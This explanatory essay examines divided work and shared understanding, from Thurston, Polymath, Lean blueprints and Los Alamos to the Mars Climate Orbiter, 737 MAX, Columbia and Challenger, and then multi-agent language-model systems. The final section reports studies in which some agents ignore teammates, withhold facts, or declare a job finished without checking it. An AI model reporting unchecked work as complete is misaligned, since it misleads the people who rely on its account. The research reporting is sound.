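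Thurston's first subject was foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems, and within a couple of years people began leaving the field. Mathematicians told one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of approachable questions remained. But his papers relied on background that most readers lacked, and some of his remarks, such as one about a foliation's "helical wobble", remained a mystery to most. Others in the field also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. By 1994, he thought few people understood the subject as it had stood at its height, although the main theorems were in print.

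He did things differently when he developed a theory of three-dimensional spaces that drew on ten branches of mathematics. At first, he writes, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". He sent notes to about 1,200 people, and participants in many seminars reported that they had spent three weeks working out a single section. He put more effort into teaching his ways of thinking than into publishing every theorem he could prove, and the field flourished.

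According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, and he never fully published the proof in question. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that he had steered the discussion away from the need for proof in the written record. His explanation of why mathematicians left the field of foliations is also only his own view of his career.

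Even so, Thurston's experience is good evidence that a theorem can pass from one person to another on paper without much of the understanding behind it. It is weaker evidence that only a single mind could have found the theorem, and Thurston himself didn't think so. He compared mathematicians to a soccer team, in which the player who scores depends on the rest, and he thought a group's shared ideas make some theorems almost inevitable. An idea that only one person understands may also be of little use to anyone else. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* notes that only a handful of people can follow Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of a famous conjecture about whole numbers.

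### The first Polymath project

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematics together in public. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes his idea as many mathematicians making a large number of small contributions, instead of a few working intensively in private. Ought later proposed something similar, but in Gowers's version everybody could read everything.

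Gowers chose a theorem about a kind of tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. Label each square of an ordinary board with two digits from 1 to 3. A combinatorial line is the set of squares that a pattern such as $2x$ or $xx$ produces as $x$ runs from 1 to 3. The board has seven of these lines, since one of the two diagonals fits no pattern, and a player can fill six of the nine squares without completing any of them. Larger boards use strings of $n$ digits from 1 to $k$. The density Hales-Jewett theorem holds that for any fraction $\delta > 0$, however small, once $n$ is large enough, every set of at least

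$$\delta k^n$$

strings contains a combinatorial line.

Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof used advanced tools from another branch of mathematics, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. According to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*, many comments arrived within a day, and he announced a solution within six weeks. He and the physicist Michael Nielsen later reported that 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments. The argument was scattered over hundreds of these comments, and turning it into a paper took until October. In *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), the participants explain that they posted their thoughts as they had them, so anyone can still read how they found the proof.

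Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur later mapped how 1,228 comments referred to one another and estimated how much each had mattered to the proof. A small fraction of the participants wrote most of the material, above all Gowers and Terence Tao, the mathematicians whose blogs hosted the discussion. But according to the summary of the analysis in *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012), almost everyone contributed something influential, and some people who wrote only a few comments had a large effect. Scientific American described the work as less widely shared, with just six people, all professional mathematicians, standing out.

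Polymath is good evidence against the claim that a new proof has to come from one person. It is much weaker evidence that bounded workers could produce one, because even someone who posted a single useful comment had years of training and could first read the whole discussion for as long as they liked. We also can't tell from Cranshaw and Kittur's map what would have happened without Gowers and Tao. A brief comment helps only if somebody sees where it fits, and the people who had followed the discussion most closely were probably best able to do that.

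Newcomers still had trouble catching up. In *update on the polymath project*, Nielsen compared Polymath with an online chess match in which a large team of volunteers had managed to take in new players halfway through. A chess player needs to know only the current position, and one team member, Irina Krush, kept a public tree of the best analysis. A half-finished proof has no comparable record of everything that matters, so someone has to write a summary for newcomers.

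### Who writes the blueprint

Mathematicians have since found a way to divide proofs much more finely, by writing them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Once Lean has checked the proof of a lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one), later proofs can use only what the lemma states, not how it was proved. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, call this an abstraction boundary, because it separates what a thing does from how it works inside. The person who proves a lemma and the person who uses it need to share only its statement.

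Lean would have caught the error in the footbridge's weight limits, because it would have rejected any attempted proof that they kept the total weight within what the supports can bear. It would not have caught the corrosion, because it would have accepted a proof that ignored metals if the definition of a safe bridge didn't mention them.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment tested this approach on a hard result. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, challenged the Lean community to verify a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen and thought might be his most important so far. Commelin and Topaz led the volunteers, about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, who finished in July 2022. Scholze wanted the proof checked partly because it was so complicated. He wrote that while looking for it, he was "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my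 'RAM'". If that is right, even the person who finds a breakthrough does not have to hold all of it in mind at once, which weakens the most literal form of the one-mind view.

A blueprint is a document in ordinary mathematical language that breaks a proof into lemmas and records which ones depend on which. A volunteer picks a lemma, reads its statement and a short informal proof, and writes a version that Lean accepts. She may assume every earlier lemma, even if nobody has proved it yet. The blueprint described in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) has 179 lemmas. Its writers wanted readers who were not experts in the field to understand each lemma from its own text and the definitions and lemmas it refers to. This project is among the closest real examples of Ought's self-contained tasks.

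In 2023, Tao used a blueprint for the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, which he and three colleagues had just proved. The theorem concerns a set $A$ of equally long strings of 0s and 1s, which are added digit by digit without carrying. If the set of all sums of two members of $A$ has at most $K$ times as many members as $A$, then shifted copies of one subgroup (a set that contains all its own sums) cover $A$. The subgroup is no larger than $A$, and the number of copies grows only as a power of $K$. Volunteers completed the main proof in Lean and, according to Reservoir's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, went on to several of its consequences.

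In a post quoted by the mathematician John D. Cook, Tao called the amount of "decoupling" remarkable. Contributors could prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall proof. Mathematicians who did understand it could work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean works.

Some people still had to understand the overall proof. Tao (2023) wrote that he had been able to draft the blueprint himself, largely from the published paper, before most of the Lean work began. He expected a larger project to need a significant group of people for this. *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, Commelin and Massot, 2023) began as Scholze's lecture notes, which Commelin and Massot edited and expanded. Early in that project, Commelin identified two strands that people could pursue independently (*liquid tensor experiment*, 2021). Scholze answered mathematical questions throughout, according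 to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). These projects show that a crowd can check a proof in small pieces after a few people have found and understood it, but they don't test whether the crowd could have found it.

Some mathematical knowledge also doesn't fit into lemmas. Commelin and Topaz describe a technique in which mathematicians prove facts about networks and similar objects by first reducing the problem to connected objects. The objects, the meaning of "connected" and the way the pieces join all vary, so no single theorem covers every case, and a mathematician has to learn the strategy and adapt it. A worker who receives only finished statements would never see the strategy.

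The Equational Theories Project comes closer to discovery. Its goal was to determine, for about 22 million pairs of simple algebraic laws, whether every operation that obeys the first law must also obey the second. Nobody knew the answers in advance, so nobody could write a blueprint first. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), contributors made progress by noticing structural ideas that helped automatic provers settle one or more pairs of laws. People can trust the result without holding all the answers in mind. But the problem was unusually easy to divide because it began as a list of separate questions, and people still had to see the patterns connecting them.

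Mathematicians have had results that nobody fully grasps since at least 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with whether the theorem was true and arose because people wanted to understand why it was. The computation is enough for someone who only needs to color a map, but a mathematician hoping to get an idea for the next theorem from it has more reason to be dissatisfied.

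### Wartime Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss the whole project at a weekly colloquium. Many other workers still knew little about the project as a whole. In recollections preserved by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a woman who did calculations said she knew her work might help end the war quickly and asked no questions.

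The physicist Richard Feynman helped test a procedure for simulating the atomic bomb's explosion before the machines for it arrived. One woman only multiplied, another only added, another only cubed numbers, and each passed a card to the next. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled that this was much faster than having each person do every step. The women matched the machines' predicted speed until they got tired. They may not have needed to understand the whole calculation, because somebody else had broken it into simple steps.

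Feynman's better-known story is about the young soldiers who ran the IBM accounting machines. They punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant, and completed three problems in nine months. Feynman then got permission to tell them what the work was for. They were excited, began working at night without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

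That is a ninefold increase in the monthly rate. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, reports a similar increase from laboratory histories. The group went from less than one problem a month to 12 between April and July 1945. But Archer attributes a major part of the increase to running up to three problems at once on machines that would otherwise have stood idle, which could triple the output by itself. Faster multiplying machines had also come into use in November 1944. Feynman says the leader he replaced in January had been neglecting the group to print tables of arctangents. The operators, who had started with no experience of such machines, had a year's practice by then, and the first test of the bomb was approaching. We can't tell from this evidence how much of the gain came from the lecture.

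One of the operators' inventions did depend on knowing how the calculation worked. When they found a mistake, they used to rerun the whole deck of about 50 cards. Then they noticed that a wrong number affects only nearby cards on the next pass, and spreads a little further on each pass after that. So they ran a small deck of ten cards from around the mistake, which moved through the machines faster than the main deck, caught up with it and replaced the bad cards. Someone who knew only that she had to multiply the numbers on each card would have had little reason to think of this. The invention suggests that workers who understand a process can improve it in ways its designer didn't plan.

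Secrecy was more dangerous at Oak Ridge, the plant in Tennessee that separated the explosive form of uranium. The workers didn't know how the bomb worked. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had made sure the plant would never hold that much. But the Army didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so that a hundredth of that amount could start a deadly reaction in solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem on a visit, when he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. Feynman followed and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because boxes that looked safely spaced in one room stood against a wall with more boxes on the other side.

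An officer wanted Feynman to give the plant safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and a colonel agreed after five minutes. The plant's engineers then did their own calculations and redesigned it. This resembles the case of the footbridge's bolts. At the plant, each group had followed sensible limits, but nobody who knew about neutrons and water had seen where the uranium was stored. Feynman was a famous storyteller who told this story thirty years later and made himself the hero, but the hazard he describes is real.

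He also tells a story that suggests an expert who sees a problem briefly can sometimes help people who have worked on it for too long. Before the laboratory opened, he went from group to group in Chicago to learn what each was doing. One group had spent three months on a problem. He suggested a different method, and half an hour later someone had solved it.

### Larger teams and disruptive papers

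Stories like these can easily be picked to suit either side, so researchers have also looked for patterns in large numbers of patents and papers. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he called the burden of knowledge. People can study for longer, specialize more narrowly or work in teams, and Jones found all three trends among American inventors. If he is right, fewer and fewer people can know everything relevant to a hard problem. That makes divided work more necessary, but it doesn't make workers confined to narrow tasks more capable, since Jones's inventors spend years preparing for their narrow part.

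Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) reached a conclusion that suits the other side better. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field while large teams develop existing ideas. Their measure, the disruption index, relies on later citations:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ is the number that cite both, and $N_k$ is the number that cite only the references. The score should be close to 1 if the paper makes its predecessors obsolete, because people stop citing the earlier work, and closer to $-1$ if it builds on them.

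The score is flawed because it depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose that 10 later papers cite only the paper itself, 5 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only its references. The score is $5/35$, or about 0.14. Now suppose that the paper had also listed some extra background. Three of the 10 happen to cite that background too, and another 35 papers cite the background alone. The score becomes $(7-8)/70$, or about $-0.01$, which moves the same discovery from somewhat disruptive to slightly the opposite.

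Large teams list more references on average. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) randomly removed references from papers until every team size had the same distribution of reference counts, then recalculated the index. Among scientific papers the pattern reversed, so larger teams scored higher, whether citations were counted for two years, for thirty or without any limit. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that reference lists have grown over the decades, which pushes scores toward zero. After a correction for this, team size made a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations, too little to guide decisions about how to build a team. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), however, upholds the original finding. Because a reasonable correction can reverse the effect of team size on the index, that effect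 is poor support for any view of how breakthroughs happen.

Even a perfect index would count a paper's authors without measuring how much each of them understood. It would give the same count for three people who talk every day, and may all grasp the whole paper, as for three specialists who exchange only finished results and may each grasp a third of it.

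## Engineering disasters in which no one put the pieces together

Accident investigators can often find out how much each person on an engineering project understood by reading the project's e-mails and questioning those involved. When they investigated the loss of a Mars probe, two airliner crashes and the breakup of a space shuttle, they found that in each case somebody had noticed a sign of the danger beforehand, but the people who could have acted on it never saw it or didn't understand what it meant.

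### A file in the wrong units

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California worked out its path. The orbiter flew too low when it reached Mars nine months later, and NASA never heard from it again. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) found that two pieces of software on the ground used different units.

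The orbiter steadied itself with flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel made the wheels spin ever faster, so small thrusters had to fire regularly to let them slow down. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. Ground software recorded the strength of each push in a file for the navigators. A written specification required newton-seconds, but the software used pound-force seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' program underestimated every push by that factor.

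The program therefore missed $1 - 1/4.45$, or about 77.5 percent, of each push. Suppose push $i$ happens at time $t_i$ and really adds a sideways speed of $\Delta v_i$. If we ignore gravity and later corrections, the error in the predicted position at arrival time $T$ is

$$0.775 \sum_i \Delta v_i\,(T - t_i)$$

A push of one millimeter per second, 100 days before arrival, causes an error of about 6.7 kilometers. Twenty-five such pushes in the same direction would cause an error of about 170 kilometers, roughly how far below its planned path the orbiter arrived.

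Tracking from Earth would normally reveal a drift like this, but the navigators could directly measure the effect of a push only along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and most of each push went sideways. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter once a day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. They later dropped the flip as unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

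The navigators did notice that something was wrong. For the first four months the files had formatting errors, so they estimated the thrusters' pushes themselves, using firing times sent by e-mail. Within about a week of switching to the corrected files in April 1999, they could see that the files understated the pushes. Later, one of their three ways of calculating the orbiter's path repeatedly placed it closer to Mars than the other two did.

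The navigators tried to resolve these discrepancies by e-mail instead of through the project's formal system for tracking anomalies. According to the board, they failed to get their concerns across to the spacecraft engineers. They also knew little about the spacecraft. They had joined shortly before launch, had not attended the design reviews or helped test the software, and assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier one. They learned only long after launch that the orbiter calculated its own changes in velocity, using the right units, and sent them to Earth. Comparing those figures with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake.

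On September 15 the orbiter fired its thrusters to aim for a point 226 kilometers above Mars. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The team discussed an emergency maneuver but had never prepared for one. The orbiter could survive at 80 kilometers, but it probably came within 57 kilometers of the surface. Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers, and two days after that the project found the error.

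People pay closer attention after losing a spacecraft, so one earlier telephone call might not have saved the orbiter. But the discrepancy meant much more to someone who knew how the other team calculated the pushes. The wrong units were a simpler problem, because the specification was correct and a bounded worker could have compared it with the file in ten minutes. In a press release reproduced by SpaceRef as *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA's head of space science, Edward Weiler, blamed the loss on the agency's failure to detect the error, not on the error itself.

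### A safety analysis of an earlier version

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS responded by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull the nose up.

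MCAS had become much more powerful during development. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) recounts that Boeing first designed it to work only at high speed, in conditions airline passengers rarely experience, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

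Some important documents still described the earlier version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's safety analysis stopped at Revision C of the software requirements. Revision D extended the software to low speeds, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the analysis.

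On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

Boeing also assumed that a pilot would correct an unwanted movement within four seconds. MCAS turned the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would by then have moved $0.27 \times 4 = 1.08$ degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But if the pilot took longer, MCAS would keep turning the stabilizer until it reached the new limit, more than nine seconds after the movement began. Even in 2012, before the limit rose, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing cited this in internal documents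 but never told the FAA.

The certification rules also made it easy to overlook the sensor. For a new version of an old aircraft, they covered each change and whatever the change affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS didn't affect it, so the rules didn't cover it, even though it had a large effect on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine anything that affects a change.

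Some Boeing employees asked the right questions. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. The following June another employee asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. MCAS didn't shut down in either crash. A tree of subquestions can fail in the same way when a person knows what to ask but has to rely on an answer from someone who misunderstands the system.

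The FAA received its information about MCAS in fragments. By November 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing's staff. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, while the Boeing unit that did this work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that different details of MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups" in the certification process. It believes that if FAA specialists had known all the details, they would probably have asked for further analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because the specialists would have needed little more than an accurate description of the final version in one place.

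### Doubts that faded on the way up

A piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch in January 2003. NASA (2011) puts the piece at up to 27 inches long and says it hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. The impact made a hole in the wing's heat shield. When *Columbia* returned to Earth sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the wing through the hole and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

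Film of the launch showed the strike within a day. NASA and its contractors formed a team to assess the damage, and Boeing engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam might have cut into the tiles that covered most of the shuttle. Crater was based on tests with much smaller pieces. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced Boeing engineers in California who had previously done this work. Crater predicted that the foam could have cut all the way through the tiles, but the team discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage from small debris. An experienced user might have been better able to judge whether it would also overestimate damage from such a large piece.

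The Columbia Accident Investigation Board singled out one of the slides that presented this analysis. The slide's title described the test data as indicating "conservatism", meaning that the predictions were probably too pessimistic. Its last lines gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as only 3. The foam was therefore 640 times as large as anything the predictions were based on, but the slide didn't include this ratio or explain why the difference mattered. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

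The managers running the mission then heard in a short spoken summary that the strike did not threaten the flight's safety. They heard little about the assumptions behind that conclusion. The doubts disappeared without anyone having to lie, because the engineers had put them at the bottom of a slide and whoever summarized the slide kept the main point.

The engineers also wanted pictures of the wing, which military telescopes or satellites might have provided. According to the board's account, published by Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers or managers requested images three times, and the agency missed at least eight opportunities that might have revealed the damage. A senior manager heard about the requests and asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for images. She found no one who did and ended the effort without asking the engineers who were analyzing the strike. Those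 engineers then had to prove that they needed the pictures, which was difficult without pictures of the damage.

One of these engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted an e-mail about the danger to more than a dozen officials. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that he never sent it and gave a printout to a supervisor instead. Bounded workers who share a goal may be less afraid of annoying a superior. But a worker who must reduce a page of analysis to its two most important points will still tend to drop the caveats.

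Poor summaries only partly explain the decision. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept the strikes without enough engineering evidence that they were safe. The board also concluded, in findings published by Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the mission was enough to determine what the foam had done. Managers who had seen shuttles survive so many strikes might have dismissed even a clearer slide.

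### When everyone has the data

The loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a better test of whether such disasters come from divided information, because many of the people involved had discussed the danger the night before. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the forecast was for much colder weather than at any previous launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a conference call with NASA that cold rubber might not seal the joints. After NASA officials challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

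In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers at NASA and Thiokol analyzed damaged O-rings for years and agreed that the risk was acceptable. Each time a damaged ring did no harm, similar damage seemed more normal the next time, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knew the launch was too dangerous and put the schedule first. On the night before launch, Thiokol's engineers were worried but could not support their worry with the kind of numbers both organizations expected. Most people on the call had access to the same charts and interpreted them in light of what they already believed.

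The charts also left out an important comparison. The engineers concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and one of those had launched on a warm day, so the damage didn't seem to depend much on temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. Rings had suffered on all four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 24 would include all four of the coldest is

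$$\binom{7}{4} \bigg/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626}$$

or about 1 in 300. The records of all 24 flights existed, and the calculation takes a few minutes. So people who have every relevant fact can still fail to see how the facts fit together.

Vaughan thinks communication mattered too. She describes how specialization and hierarchy hid information inside NASA even when no one was trying to conceal it, and the senior officials who gave the final approval to launch never heard about the engineers' objections. But if she is right about the shared judgment of risk, giving every worker the complete record would not have been enough. NASA would also have needed someone willing to question why damage that had once seemed alarming now seemed routine. A newcomer with no memory of the earlier flights might be more willing to ask, which is a point in favor of bounded workers.

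Commercial pressure explains much of the 737 MAX case. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) mentions the pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. A main goal of the program was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to keep the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. To that extent, the FAA's incomplete picture was convenient for Boeing. Workers with no commercial interest in the result would have less reason to divide information in this way.

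Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS over many years. It also says it told regulators about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the expanded version during test flights. The committee's report, which Democratic staff wrote, accepts that some communications mentioned the new range but says Boeing never emphasized it. If Boeing is right, the 737 MAX case resembles *Challenger* more than it first appears to, because people at the FAA had the information but did not recognize its importance.

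Accident reports also cover only projects that failed. Even if investigators found an unanswered warning in every one, the warnings would explain very little if an equally thorough search found them in nine out of ten successful projects. JPL had navigated spacecraft between planets successfully for 30 years before it lost the orbiter. No one knows every part of an airliner in detail, yet according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners had recently had only one fatal crash for every two and a half to three million flights worldwide. So engineers must have ways of combining partial knowledge that usually work.

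### What usually catches these mistakes

The simplest is an interface document, which lists what one part of a system must supply to another, in what form and in which units. Whoever writes it has to understand what both sides need. Checking data against it takes much less knowledge, and a program can often do it. The orbiter's software could have attached a unit to every number and refused to add newton-seconds to pound-force seconds. For the lander that was to follow the orbiter to Mars, the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board also wanted the people who used the software's output to approve it. These users are well placed to notice when a file meets the specification but isn't what they need.

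An end-to-end test feeds a known input into one end of a chain and checks the output at the other. A simulated thruster firing of known strength should change the orbiter's predicted path by a known amount. A change 4.45 times too small would have alerted even a tester who did not know which program was at fault. The board found no sign that anyone had run such a test properly.

Running such a test is a good task for a bounded worker, but choosing the test cases is harder. When Boeing analyzed failures of the 737 MAX's two angle sensors, it considered only the worst combination, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never examined what MCAS would do if just one sensor gave a false reading, which is far more likely. If each sensor independently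 fails on one flight in 100,000, at least one fails on about one flight in 50,000, while both fail on only one in 10 billion.

Engineers also protect a system by comparing two independent readings. The version of MCAS on a military tanker used two angle sensors, and after the crashes Boeing changed the 737 MAX's version to use two as well. A program can detect that two sensors disagree without data on the cause, such as a bird strike. But somebody has to decide what the system should do when they disagree, and switching MCAS off is sensible only if the plane is safe to fly without it.

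Large projects usually employ systems engineers to track how the parts affect one another. Like Brooks's architect, a systems engineer can leave most details to others. But she must realize, for example, that dropping a daily flip will make the thrusters fire more often, which matters to the navigators. The group that took over the orbiter after launch had no systems engineers. The board recommended appointing one for the lander, seating some navigators with the spacecraft engineers and holding a 15-minute meeting every morning where everyone could hear what was happening.

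Software could do part of this work by keeping a list of which parts depend on which and notifying everyone affected by a change. That would have helped the navigators if the list had connected the flip to the thrusters and the thrusters to the path, but it couldn't have warned them about a connection that nobody had entered. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore asked for reviews of the whole aircraft at several stages of certification, including how the crew would respond to failures. It also wanted manufacturers to have safety teams that were independent of the designers and could require design changes. Such a team needs time to learn how the aircraft works, so short-lived workers who each see one component could not easily replace it.

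Even reviewers with a broad view of a project can miss a serious flaw. In October 1999 the orbiter's board also examined the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to arrive that December, and listed eight concerns about it, including thrusters that might be too cold to fire properly. NASA lost the lander too, but a later review concluded that the most likely cause was a different problem. When the lander's legs unfolded high above the ground, their sensors probably gave a false signal that it had landed. The software stored the signal and shut the engines down about 40 meters up. Engineers already knew from tests that the legs could produce false signals, and they had required the software to ignore the sensors until the lander was close to the ground. But the programmers' requirements didn't mention the false signals, so the programmers didn't know that they had to clear a stored one.

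## What AI agents lose when they pass work to one another

The programmers of the Mars Polar Lander worked from requirements that left out a known problem with its legs. AI agents often start tasks with similar gaps in their instructions. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and it may hand parts of the job to other agents. Researchers can rerun an agent and change one thing at a time, so their experiments can separate causes that can't be separated in an accident report.

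### The same skill with a different page

A language model's skill is in its weights, which are the same in every copy and normally stay fixed while it works. Everything particular to the current job has to fit into the context window, which is the text the model can use at once. When a long job fills the window, the software around the model usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent can also save files and read them later. A subagent is a copy that another agent starts for one part of a job. Its only information about the job is what the first agent gives it and what it can look up. So agents are bounded workers too, although they can read far more than Ought's volunteers could in ten minutes.

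If a model has a window of 200,000 tokens and a project produces 2 million tokens of commands, results and reasoning, at least nine-tenths of that record is always outside the window. The agent can look up anything it saved, but only if it knows there is something to look for.

People lose more at each handoff than copies of a model do, because the next person may lack a skill the last one had. Copies of a model share even the skills that nobody has put into words, so a handoff between them mainly loses knowledge of the situation and the reasons behind it, such as what the user wanted, what has already failed and why the design looks the way it does. Any copy of a current model can explain why aluminum corrodes faster next to steel by the sea, but a copy choosing bolts for a seaside footbridge won't bring this up if nobody has told it that the deck is aluminum.

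Skill that forms during the work is an exception. A model that has just read the results of 200 failed experiments may make a better guess about the next one, even if nobody has stated the lesson. That improvement depends on the text in its context window, so compaction can remove it even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Facts that stay with one agent

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 1,600 records of language-model agents working in teams. The teams used seven popular frameworks and failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, depending on the framework. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Some agents ignored what another agent had told them, some didn't ask when an instruction was unclear, and some declared a job finished without checking it. In one case, an agent had the required username format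 from the documentation but didn't pass it on to the agent that kept supplying usernames in the wrong format. Better-defined roles and better checks helped, but many failures remained.

These rates don't measure how much harm came from dividing the work, because a single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks. The models were also no newer than early 2025. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification, but it draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether a behavior such as withholding a fact does little harm in most discussions.

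Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran a controlled test. They adapted the experiments in which students had to choose a president from facts scattered among them. In one of their tasks, four agents must decide whether to evacuate people to a hill, a town or a city. All four know seven facts, which make the hill look like the worst choice. Each also knows one fact that the others don't:

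- The river is just below the level of the bridge to the city.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together suggest that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel may be blocked. None of the four is much of a warning by itself, so an agent that knows only one of them has little reason to think it matters.

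Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Teams with the facts scattered among them chose correctly 30 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 81 percent for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent in a team and 98 percent with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested groups of people on three of the tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it, while people who had all the facts reached 60 percent. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people but only about a third for GPT-4.1, even though its copies had identical training.

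More discussion didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Accuracy was 37 percent when Li and colleagues told the agents that they might have different information, and 47 percent when the instruction was to share everything. Making one agent argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent.

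Then Li and colleagues changed how the facts reached the discussion, using 18 tasks:

| How the team worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarized each round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange before voting | 80% | 73% |
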